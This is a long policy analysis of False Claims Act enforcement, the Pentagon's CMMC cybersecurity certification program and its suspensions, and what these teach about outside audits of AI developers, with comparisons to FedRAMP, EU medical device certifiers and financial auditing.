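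Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, heard the same arguments in March 2026 in a case over drug marketing, Morgan Lewis' *Third Circuit Considers Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports. That case and one in the Fifth Circuit were still pending in September, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Supreme Court may eventually decide the question. Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett, two short of a majority, had already raised concerns in an earlier case, according to Miller Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*.

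The government's control over whistleblower suits is the best argument for allowing them. On November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government first declined to join the case, then stepped in to end it, arguing partly that the suit conflicted with federal public health policy. If the president's lawyers can do that, whistleblowers haven't taken much power from the president. But this control also means a whistleblower's case can depend on what the administration wants.

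If the Supreme Court struck down these suits, the Justice Department could still sue contractors itself, as it did with LOGZONE, but it would need another source of tips. Congress could authorize payments to people for information without letting them sue, which is how the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewards whistleblowers.

### Penalties for false claims about AI safety

The False Claims Act applies to an AI developer only where federal money is involved. Some of the largest developers do receive it. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Illumina's settlement is a useful precedent because the government alleged that the company had falsely told federal agencies its software met cybersecurity standards. A developer that sold the Pentagon a model while lying about how well it protected the weights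 could face a similar case, especially if the department writes the security framework from Section 1513 into its contracts.

Triple damages under the False Claims Act are a weak deterrent when the price is tiny. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. Triple damages on that price would be $3, so the deterrent would have to come from the penalty for each claim, and one invoice counts as one claim. The Act would not apply at all if a developer misled the public about a model that no agency had bought.

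Other laws cover some of what the Act misses.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum | Who enforces it | Reward for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Knowingly false claims for federal money | Three times the loss, plus a penalty for each claim | Justice Department and whistleblowers | 15 to 30 percent |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | None |
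| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Breach of the developer's duties, or misleading answers to the European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None |
| Federal consumer protection law | Deceptive claims to customers | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None |
| Securities law | Material falsehoods told to investors | Depends on the gain and the harm | SEC and investors | 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million |

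SB 53's prohibitions are the closest to the Act's, and they apply even to developers that don't sell to the government. But its maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one that earns $10 billion. The EU could fine the larger company $300 million. SB 53 also excuses statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This exception is fair, but it will be hard to show that a statement falls outside it while frameworks are as ambiguous as OpenAI's was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

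The FTC doesn't have to show that a company knew its claim was false. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when testing found 53 percent accuracy on ordinary text. Workado's claim resembles a contractor's inflated score, but the case ended with an order to stop making unsupported claims and no fine. Consumer law is also a poor fit for the most serious risks, because the people a stolen model could harm may never have bought a product based on a company's claims.

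Securities law has more force, because investors have lost or risked money and can sue. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The law also covers private companies when they sell shares. But the false claim has to be important to investors, and some might not care that a developer had skipped a safety test, particularly if that brought the product out sooner.

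The defense cases suggest that the choice of penalty matters less than whether insiders will come forward. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a danger or a violation, if their work involves assessing or managing serious risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Senator Charles Grassley, who led the 1986 changes to the False Claims Act, introduced a federal bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers. It offered reinstatement and back pay but no share of any penalty.

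Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people whose pay is mostly in stock. In 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that the company's exit agreements could cost them their vested equity if they criticized it, and OpenAI dropped the terms after an outcry. If California paid whistleblowers the same percentage as the Act does, a whistleblower could receive at most $300,000 for a single violation, about a year's salary at a frontier developer. If the penalty were 3 percent of revenue, a whistleblower at a company with $10 billion in revenue could receive at least $45 million.

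Rewards that large would attract weak complaints as well as good ones, and they could make colleagues wary of writing down doubts about a model. A legislature could limit both problems by tying the reward to a short list of precise statements that a named executive signs each year, such as which tests the company ran before release and who had access to the model weights. CMMC's annual affirmation works this way. A regulator should also have the final say on whether to bring a case, but it should have to publish its reasons for declining so that it can't quietly protect a favored developer.

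### When the assessor gets it wrong

The False Claims Act covers people who cause someone else to make a false claim, so an assessor who knowingly certified an insecure contractor could be liable. The Justice Department has pursued such third parties in other industries. The consulting firm McKinsey paid $323 million over its advice to the opioid maker Purdue and related conflicts of interest. A closer parallel is Renaissance Imaging, a radiology group that paid $2.35 million over allegations that it had written reports falsely supporting another company's diagnoses. A C3PAO's certificate also supports another company's claim for payment.

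None of the nine defense settlements involved an assessor. Careless assessors have less to fear from the Act, since a team that misses an unpatched server because it was rushing has probably not been reckless. Other remedies are weak. The contractor hires the C3PAO but has no reason to sue over a mistake that lets it pass, and the Defense Department, which bears the risk, has no contract with the C3PAO. The Cyber AB can withdraw the C3PAO's authorization, but only if someone notices the mistake.

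A Reuters article, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026), warns that a contractor's reliance on a poorly vetted C3PAO could count as reckless disregard. This seems overstated for an ordinary contractor, which picks a firm from the official marketplace and cannot see the Cyber AB's files. A certificate is more likely to help the contractor, as evidence that it believed it complied. It would not help a contractor that hid a system from the assessors or let its security lapse afterward.

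In any scheme that combines outside assessment with penalties, a failed assessment makes it harder for a company to deny that it knew about its problems, but a pass makes its false statements easier to excuse. A lenient assessor therefore both misses the problem and gives the company a defense.

AI evaluators should be liable for misreporting their own work, such as by claiming to have tested the final version of a model when they tested an earlier one, or by hiding that the developer limited their access. They should not be punished for failing to find a dangerous ability as long as even the best tests can miss one. A few hundred people do this work, and many of them would stop if an honest miss could ruin them. Those who stayed would have a reason to avoid the riskiest models, which most need outside testing.

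## Changing the rules while the market is forming

A firm that wants to assess contractors spends money long before it earns any. It has to secure its own network, pass a government assessment, pay the Cyber AB and hire certified staff, expecting that the Defense Department will make contractors buy its services. The department has halted CMMC twice since 2020, both times largely because of the cost to small businesses.

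### From five levels to three

Congress gave the department until February 1, 2020, to develop a cybersecurity framework for its suppliers, and the department published the first version of CMMC at the end of January. That version had five levels. Level 1 covered 17 basic practices, Level 3 covered the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 plus 20 the department had added, and Level 5 covered 171 practices in all. Above Level 1, assessors also had to judge a company's "process maturity", meaning whether it had documented, planned and reviewed its security work. Almost every contractor needed a certificate from a private assessor, even if it held no CUI, and no company could get one while it still had gaps to fix.

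The department put this version into its purchasing rules through an interim rule, which an agency can issue before it has considered public comments. The rule took effect on November 30, 2020, with a five-year phase-in. It drew about 750 comments, according to the Federal Register, and in March 2021 the department began an internal review. GAO reports that companies had complained about the program's complexity, the number of requirements and, above all, the price of outside assessments, and that many of the complaints came from small businesses.

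In November 2021 the Department of Defense suspended its pilot contracts and announced a simpler program, according to a later department notice. The new version dropped two of the five levels, the 20 added requirements and the judgments of maturity. It also let companies without CUI assess themselves and gave companies with CUI a limited time to close some gaps.

Most of these changes were sensible. The 20 extra requirements had turned CMMC into a second standard competing with NIST's, and sending an assessor to check 17 basic practices at a company with no CUI would have used scarce staff for little benefit. But the redesign also removed most of the assessors' expected customers. In 2020 the department estimated that at least 220,966 companies would need a certificate. In 2024 it estimated that 76,598 would need one from a C3PAO, roughly 65 percent fewer, though it made the two estimates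 in different ways.

| Date | What the department did | What it meant for outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Published the five-level model | Almost every contractor would need a certificate |
| September 2020 | Issued the interim purchasing rule | Pilot contracts first, then a five-year phase-in |
| November 2021 | Suspended the pilots and announced three levels | Only some contractors with CUI would need a certificate |
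| December 2023 | Proposed a program rule | Many contractors' outside IT providers would need certificates too |
| October 2024 | Issued the final program rule | IT providers no longer needed their own; C3PAOs could begin certifying contractors within months |
| September 2025 | Issued the final purchasing rule | Contracts could include CMMC requirements from November 10, 2025 |
| July 2026 | Suspended Phase 2 | Contracts may not require a certificate |

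The department took four years to get from the 2021 announcement to the first contracts. The original five-year phase-in was due to end before then, on September 30, 2025.

### The second halt

In a memo on July 13, 2026, Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand its supplier base quickly (Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). The department cited prohibitive costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated regulatory timelines (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day*, 2026). Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition, said the pause would keep companies from having to leave defense work, according to the Department of War.

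The shortage was a better reason to slow the later phases than to stop in November, since the department had forecast that few companies would need certificates in the first year. The cost complaint was years old, but the decision still surprised companies that had built businesses on the deadline. Emil Sayegh, who runs the compliance firm CyberSheath, described that surprise in Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026).

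Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days. Its members came from the department's acquisition, intelligence, legal, public affairs and legislative offices, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the White House, but she would not name them or say how many there were, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Its instructions, as Troutman Pepper Locke describes them, were to recommend a framework that replaced costly third-party compliance models with "scalable security measures", which partly settled the outcome of the review in advance.

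In the meantime, the department said it would use the "Brilliant at the Basics" Top 10 as a practical benchmark for contractors' ordinary computers and industrial equipment, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The 110 requirements still apply, but the shorter list suggests what officials care about most.

Contractors and others sent the task force more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages, and Davies said that people, not AI, were reading all of them. More than 3,000 people also attended meetings around the country. Harper reported that the reading was still under way on September 9, two days before the task force's 60 days ran out. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that the department had already formalized the pause on September 3.

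Davies said that more than half of the respondents favored the pause and some reform. This is weak evidence of what contractors in general want. The request for comments was titled "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden" and began by asking for the five most prohibitive costs and burdens, so companies content with the program had less reason to answer. Many respondents were also not contractors. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which draws on reporting by Federal News Network, 509 of the 997 responses covered by internal summaries came from the defense industry.

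Hive Systems, a security company that sells CMMC services, also describes the options that the task force outlined in October. Some would clarify the existing program through more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, and plainer explanations of which systems need protection. The slower options are to give companies credit for work done under other security frameworks, change the time allowed for closing certain gaps, and move to revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form.

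None of these options would abolish outside assessment, and a restart would bring it back. The July instructions had called for replacing it, so the responses seem to have changed some minds. But the department has not adopted the options. In early December its program page still described CMMC as paused in Phase 1, with no date for Phase 2.

Someone, most likely an assessment firm, could also challenge the suspension in court. The regulation that set out the four phases went through public comment and has the force of law, and an analysis in Lawfare argues that the department can't suspend such a rule by memo. If the memos are only guidance, they lack the power to suspend it, and if they change the rule, the department needed to ask for public comment or show good cause for not doing so. This argument is stronger for the period after November 10, when the regulation called for Phase 2 to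 begin, than for the months before, when the department had discretion over whether to require a C3PAO. If the challenge succeeded, the department could still go through the full process and reach the same result.

### How much of the cost comes from the outside check

The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768. The SBA's estimate was up to $593,800. These figures measure different things, though much of the public argument treated them as competing estimates of the same cost.

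The department counted only the cost of assessing and affirming compliance, and left out the cost of the security measures at Levels 1 and 2 because contractors already had to have them. The SBA counted everything a company spends to comply. The department's lowest figure is for a larger company assessing itself at Level 1, and its highest is for a larger company hiring a C3PAO at Level 2. Both estimates include small companies that hold CUI.

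| Estimate for a small company at Level 2 | With a C3PAO | Assessing itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2024, assessment only | $104,670 | $37,196 | $67,474 |
| SBA, 2026, total compliance | About $593,800 | About $388,600 | About $205,200 |

So the outside check accounts for at most $205,200 of the SBA's total, or 35 percent. A company would spend the other $388,600 anyway, on security the government already requires and on assessing itself. If the department's estimate is roughly right, self-assessment accounts for about $37,000 of that, leaving about $350,000, or 59 percent of the total, for security.

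Even $205,200 probably overstates the cost of the check. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* separates the cost of the assessment from the cost of preparing evidence and fixing gaps. A company that expects an assessor will prepare more evidence, hire an adviser and perhaps pay for a practice assessment. It may also fix gaps it would have overlooked or ignored in a self-assessment, which improves its security. The department expected a C3PAO to charge a small company only about $31,000, for 120 hours of work. Actual prices may be higher while assessors are scarce.

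The SBA's figures also deserve some caution. SBA (2026) describes them as what costs "can reach", so they are high estimates, not averages, and the news release does not explain how the agency calculated them. The release also says that Phase 2 would have sent more than 120,000 small businesses into a system with "only about 100 approved assessors". Those 100 are firms, not people, and the department expected only about 56,700 small companies ever to need an outside assessment.

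Contractors' accounts support both sides of the dispute. One small manufacturer told its industry group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, that the third-party assessment was its largest cost with the least direct return, because a company has already put its security in place by the time the assessor arrives. That is true of a company that would have done the work anyway, but many contractors did not meet the requirements until somebody was coming to check.

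Other members said that without a C3PAO, they would still have to pay for government-grade cloud services, security software, staff to run it all and constant document updates. One complained that consultants and C3PAOs could reach different conclusions about the same network, so contractors spent money guarding against an assessor's preferences instead of fixing known weaknesses. According to Hive Systems, the wider group of respondents also often cited software licenses, specialized systems and documentation.

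The government creates some of the cost. The same member had received material marked as CUI that appeared to contain only public information about companies. Each wrongly marked file can bring more of a contractor's computers into the assessment. Davies's office acknowledged in September that inconsistent marking had caused "operational friction". Better marking would save contractors money without weakening protection, and the department can do it without changing the CMMC regulation.

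### Assessors and contractors who moved early

By suspending Phase 2, the department spared future contractors the cost of an outside assessment, but about 2,000 contractors had already paid for Level 2 certificates. If each spent between $67,474 and $205,200 more than it would have on a self-assessment, together they spent an extra $135 million to $410 million on certificates that defense contracts are no longer allowed to require. The total is probably closer to the lower figure, and some of the 2,000 would have wanted a certificate anyway.

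Companies that already earned a C3PAO certificate can still use it for contracts that ask only for a self-assessment, but competitors that waited can now bid for the same work with scores they gave themselves. The Cyber AB asked the department to preserve the certificates in whatever comes next. When the revised program began, the department set a good precedent by letting companies convert a perfect score from an earlier government assessment into a Level 2 certificate, valid for three years from the date of that assessment.

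The assessment firms had more at stake. If a C3PAO spent what the SBA estimates for a small contractor that assesses itself, its cost of entry was about $410,000, including $21,000 in fees to the Cyber AB. The total for 110 firms would be $45 million. The true figure is probably lower, since many were security companies with well-protected networks. The Cyber AB notes that passing DIBCAC's assessment doesn't qualify C3PAOs for defense work of their own.

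At $150,000 a year each, a plausible cost with benefits, three idle assessors would cost a C3PAO $450,000 over a one-year pause, more than it spent to enter the market. Few firms will pay that. The natural alternative is to have the assessors advise contractors, but they may not assess companies they have advised in the past three years. The longer the pause lasts, the more companies each assessor will have to turn away when assessments resume.

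Assessors and contractors had already learned from the 2021 redesign that the program might change. A contractor that rushed to prepare for the five-level version spent money on 20 requirements that were later dropped, while one that ignored that version lost nothing. Contractors would also have done well to ignore the November 2026 deadline. Each halt therefore makes the next deadline less believable and rewards the companies least interested in security. The small manufacturer that saw little return from outside assessment also said changing interpretations may lead small businesses to delay investments or replace tools they have already bought.

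The market has not collapsed. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* reports that C3PAOs were still scheduling and performing assessments after the announcement. In a summer survey by Redspin, a C3PAO, 78 percent of respondents were continuing toward certification or already had it, and 22 percent had delayed or slowed their efforts. About a fifth had stopped spending on certification. Redspin sells assessments, so it benefits if contractors think their competitors are continuing. The survey also looks small, since the published percentages exactly match what a sample of about 64 organizations would produce.

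Its figures on large contractors are the most useful, because a company that passes CUI to subcontractors can demand certificates from them even if the government does not. Among the prime contractors, 23 percent were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors, 40 percent had not decided, and the remaining 37 percent were presumably keeping them. If that holds more widely, private demand will keep some assessors in business, but probably not enough for a program that would eventually need several times as many.

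### The argument over the pause

Davies and the SBA argue that the department needs more suppliers quickly and that CMMC was driving small ones away. Some of these small suppliers make parts that few other companies produce. If one leaves, the department immediately loses a source of supply, while the benefit of improving its security is uncertain. SBA Administrator Kelly Loeffler said that mission-critical small businesses had told the agency they were being pushed out. Davies also objects that a check every three years provides little evidence of a company's security in between.

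The Cyber AB and Katie Arrington want to keep the outside check and reform it. Arrington, who later served as the department's Chief Information Officer, is defending a program she led at its start. She argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026). The Cyber AB argues that other small companies can meet the 110 requirements because most C3PAOs are themselves small businesses that have done so. This is limited evidence, because one would expect security firms to meet the requirements more easily than a machine shop with one part-time administrator.

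Nobody in this argument proposes dropping the 110 requirements for companies with CUI. The disagreement is about whether companies will meet them without an outside check, and how many would leave defense work because of that check. The SBA's case is weak on the second point because its news release says that many firms left or considered leaving, but gives no number and doesn't separate firms driven away by the assessment from those driven away by the security work. The suspension helps only a company that can afford $388,600 but not $593,800. A company that can't afford the first figure must still either leave or falsely claim to comply.

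If the cost of security is the main problem, the suspension is the wrong remedy. The Cyber AB suggests tax credits or grants instead. Covering the extra cost of an outside assessment for all 56,700 small companies would take $3.8 billion to $11.6 billion every three years, well under 1 percent of the defense budget. The Cyber AB would also let companies count certificates they hold under other accredited schemes. It suggests abolishing Level 1, arguing that protecting federal contract information may not be worth the cost. That is an easy concession, since C3PAOs do no Level 1 assessments.

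A pause was easier to justify than the full pause the department chose. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) accepts that contractors and assessors were unevenly prepared but adds that the threat continued during the pause. MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* reports that security specialists disagreed about whether to adjust the assessments or measure security in some other way. The department could have kept Phase 2 for its most sensitive contracts while it worked that out. Instead it stopped everything, and three months later its task force was considering a narrower start.

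### AI rules that moved

Lawmakers have also postponed or rewritten AI rules, often before they took effect. The largest delay is to the European Union's AI Act, which was to impose duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, from August 2, 2026, and on AI built into regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would follow and many countries had not appointed the authorities to enforce the act. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to move the two dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

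The EU's reasons resemble the Pentagon's, but its delay does less harm to firms planning to sell assessments because it came with new dates. Notified bodies, the private firms that certify regulated products in Europe, can use those dates to decide how many AI specialists to hire and when. A C3PAO doesn't know whether Phase 2 will begin in 2027, later or never. The EU's delay also has a limited effect on third-party assessment, because the AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems that aren't part of regulated products assess those systems themselves.

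The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, just after the code of practice was finished. The comparison is imperfect because those duties fall on a few large companies and the code was much less detailed than a full set of technical standards. Still, the EU kept the start date where companies had guidance to follow.

American AI audit requirements have been much less predictable. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors every year from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois then adopted one that starts in 2028. Anyone planning an auditing business around these bills would have had to change their plans repeatedly.

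In California, as in the Pentagon's program, the outside check is gone but developers still report on themselves. Outside checks are easier to cut than self-reporting because their cost is visible and falls on identifiable companies, while the false claims they prevent are hard to see.

Federal policy adds to the uncertainty. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado's legislature also postponed its law on high-risk AI in August 2025, five months before it was due to take effect. An auditor hiring staff to work under the Illinois law has to allow for a court or Congress overriding it, or the state legislature reconsidering it.

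### What evaluators need before they invest

This uncertainty means that firms need to expect more years of work before they invest. Suppose a firm would have to spend $1 million in 2027 to hire and train a team for Illinois audits, and expects to earn $400,000 a year from them. If the law is certain to take effect, the firm recovers its money in two and a half years. If the firm thinks there is an even chance that the audits will never happen, it needs to expect five years of audits if they do happen to justify the same spending. Some firms will not plan that far ahead in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

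The Illinois market is also tiny. Five audits a year, each taking ten people six months, come to 25 person-years of work. At $300,000 per person-year, that is $7.5 million a year shared among all the auditors. A large accounting firm could treat this as a sideline that brings in other clients, but a specialist firm with no other customers would be exposed to any change in Illinois law.

A government can reduce this risk most directly by paying for work before the requirement starts. If Illinois or a foundation paid for five trial audits in 2027, at the same $7.5 million, evaluators would have income and practice, and the state would learn what the audits could find. The Defense Department planned pilot contracts in 2020 but halted them the following year. C3PAOs could earn money from voluntary assessments before CMMC requirements began appearing in contracts in November 2025, but they had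 no guaranteed customers.

Evaluators also need to know in advance what would move the date. The European Commission proposed a good approach in November 2025, when it sought to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties. The duties would begin a set period after the standards were ready, but no later than a fixed final date. Without a final date, a regulator could delay indefinitely by never declaring the standards ready, while a fixed date alone can force companies to comply before the standards exist. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead because companies find them easier to plan around. Tying the start to readiness and setting a final date seems better for a market that has yet to form, provided that the final date holds.

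A regulator could remove much of companies' reason to wait by promising that an audit completed under one version of the rules will count until it expires, even if the next version differs. This does little harm when the early work was good. In AI, the promise would suit audits of how a company protects its models or follows its procedures. It is harder to justify for tests of the models themselves, because a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

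Evaluators will also invest more readily if entering the market costs less. Much of a C3PAO's expense goes into securing its own network. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises. This could obstruct an audit, but it would also spare a small evaluator the cost of securing those documents itself. A government could instead provide a secure facility, so that evaluators would not depend on the developer for a place to work.

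Independent evaluators such as METR would survive a postponed law because donations provide most of their funding. But a law can give them a right of access, and without that right they have little reason to train for audits that developers may refuse.

It would be a mistake for governments to promise not to change the tests used in AI audits. The Pentagon has kept contractors on an edition of NIST's standard from before 2024, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warns that civilian agencies may soon require the newer one, which would leave some contractors working to both. AI tests go out of date much faster than cybersecurity standards. Governments should commit to the rules that determine whether evaluators have customers: who must undergo an audit, from when, and who pays. They can revise the tests as often as the technology requires, as long as they give evaluators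 enough notice to prepare and don't make them start over.

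## Checking the lessons against other certification schemes

CMMC's record alone can't show which of its problems come with any outside assessment and which come from the Pentagon's own choices. Three older schemes help separate them: the US government's program for approving cloud services, the European Union's rules for medical devices, and the auditing of companies listed on American stock exchanges. In all three, as in CMMC, the company being assessed pays its assessor.

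### Cloud services: a queue inside the government

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), established in 2011, lets federal agencies share one security review of a cloud product instead of each doing its own. The Pentagon also requires cloud services that hold defense contractors' CUI to meet FedRAMP's standards. Traditionally, a private assessor tested the product, an agency that wanted to use it sponsored the application, and FedRAMP's own staff made the final check.

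Costs were as hard to determine as they are for CMMC. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because companies and agencies calculated costs differently.

FedRAMP also had a shortage, but of government reviewers rather than private assessors. According to FedRAMP (2025), the program had approved little more than 350 services in 13 years, and in October 2024 nearly 90 were waiting for a final review that often took more than a year. Private assessors had already finished with these products, which were waiting for a small government office to recheck the work, much as C3PAOs waited for DIBCAC. Training more private assessors would have made that queue longer.

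FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff to the backlog and cleared it within a year, approving 144 services when it had planned for 50. Part of the gain came from less demanding reviews, as the program's board let reviewers concentrate on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk for themselves. Former employees told ProPublica that the program, with about two dozen staff and a $10 million budget, had become a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says oversight is stronger than before, but also that the program's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure ...". The number of approvals is therefore weak evidence of how good the reviews were.

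Client-paid assessors face the same pressure in FedRAMP, which acknowledged it by encouraging them to tell its reviewers in confidence what they would not put in a report their client would read. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, said privately that they could not get the information they needed about GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet and stands by its official recommendation.

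FedRAMP's reviewers spent 480 hours on Microsoft's GCC High before ending the review in October 2023. A new team restarted it in 2024 and wrote that it lacked confidence in assessing the product's security. FedRAMP approved the product that December anyway, with conditions, largely because several agencies already relied on it. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, and in a blog post it called recent reporting on the approval flawed. Whether or not the documentation was adequate, the private warnings reached the government and did not change the result. Agencies had been free to install the product during the review, so by the end a refusal would have hurt them as well as Microsoft. CMMC's original design avoided this problem by requiring a certificate before the contract.

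FedRAMP has had less trouble with accreditation. It relies on the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, which approves laboratories and inspection firms in many fields, rather than on a new nonprofit dependent on one program's fees. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, the association checks each assessor every year and fully reassesses it every two years. An assessor must complete at least two assessments in two years to stay on the list, and one that loses its recognition twice can never return. Even so, some of the 13 cloud companies that GAO questioned for its 2024 report complained about inconsistent assessors, as CMMC contractors do. An established accreditor can keep out unqualified firms, but qualified firms can still interpret the same requirement differently.

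FedRAMP is trying to reduce inconsistency and paperwork with a redesign called 20x. Companies now report "Key Security Indicators", which measure results, instead of describing their security in long documents, and they automate as much of the measurement as they can. A CMMC assessor might read a policy on multifactor authentication and test a few accounts, while a 20x company could run a program that checks every account and reports the share that comply. The assessor then checks whether the program measures what the company claims. FedRAMP tells assessors to inspect the running service because documents can't prove that a safeguard works.

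There are few results so far. The first pilot, in 2025, drew 26 submissions, more than the program expected, and it finished reviewing only 13 of them, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full certificate at the middle level of sensitivity in the fall of 2026. Nearly 100 products were in the process by then, including some from Anthropic, and OpenAI's ChatGPT already had a pilot certificate. These certificates cover how well a service protects data, not whether a model gives dangerous answers. Nobody has yet published evidence that automated checks catch more security problems than the old documents did.

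FedRAMP's rule change is a better precedent. The program tested 20x in public while the old process kept running. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gave companies almost a year's notice that the program would stop taking new applications under the old process on June 11, 2027. Assessors therefore had work throughout, which C3PAOs could not count on after the Pentagon's second halt. FedRAMP had learned from a mistake in 2024, when it closed one of its two approval routes before a replacement existed and members of Congress from both parties complained that the program was in limbo.

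### Medical devices: a shortage, then a surplus

Europe's medical device rules are an example of a government raising the standard for assessors and for the things they assess at the same time. Private certifiers called notified bodies must approve most medical devices that carry more than minimal risk before companies can sell them in the EU. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system without noticing the industrial silicone.

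The EU adopted stricter regulations in 2017. Manufacturers had to supply more clinical evidence, even for devices already on the market, and every notified body had to get approved again. The main regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The figures below are from a press release by Team-NB (2026), the notified bodies' trade association. The first column covers every approved body, and the others cover only the association's members, which made up about four-fifths of the total by 2025.

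| End of year | Approved bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Assessment staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 | – |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 | 2,278 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 2,655 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 2,881 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 3,631 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 3,358 |

The gap between applications and certificates overstates the queue, because some applications fail and others only request changes to existing certificates. There was still a shortage. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, the notified bodies had issued 1,990 new ones, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission funded.

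In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, but only for manufacturers that applied to a notified body by May 26, 2024, and signed a contract with one by that September. The condition seems to have worked. The institute's surveys recorded 20,424 applications in February 2024 and 25,987 in June, the largest rise between any two of its counts. CMMC's deadline produced no similar rush.

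Unprepared applicants slowed the work in both places. Team-NB says that 65 percent of the files manufacturers submitted in 2025 lacked at least half of the required information. A new certificate most often took 13 to 18 months, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The survey also confirms that the number of firms is a poor measure of capacity, since 33 of the 41 bodies it covered had issued fewer than 300 certificates each, while two had issued more than 1,000.

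The bodies responded to demand by increasing their assessment staff by about 60 percent from 2021 to 2024. In 2025 they cut employees by 8 percent and contractors by 21 percent, the first fall in more than a decade, and Team-NB warns that some bodies may close. Its director, Françoise Schlemmer, said manufacturers were holding back applications because they expected looser rules (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*). The Commission proposed such rules on December 16, 2025, including fewer audits and certificates that no longer expire.

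Most of the cuts must have come before that announcement. Manufacturers may have expected it, since the Commission had been reviewing the regulations since 2024. The extension probably also contributed, because it pulled applications forward into 2024 and then gave companies years to finish. Team-NB has an interest in blaming the proposal, which would reduce its members' work. On either explanation, a government decision changed demand faster than assessors could adjust. Training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so the bodies can't quickly replace those they lose. Applications for devices that use AI fell by half in 2025, to 86 under the main regulation, so the bodies are getting less of the practice they will need when the EU's AI Act applies to those products.

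The notified body system doesn't share some of CMMC's other problems. National authorities approve notified bodies, with experts from the Commission and other countries taking part, so no accreditor depends on the bodies' fees for its survival. The bodies also had other income while they waited, because Team-NB's members had issued 21,142 certificates under an international quality standard for device makers. A C3PAO set up only for CMMC has no such income.

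### Financial audits: paid by the client, inspected by the public

Every company listed on an American stock exchange must hire outside accountants to check its financial statements. The accountants are supposed to work for investors, but the company pays them. In 2000, the energy trader Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships Enron had created. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

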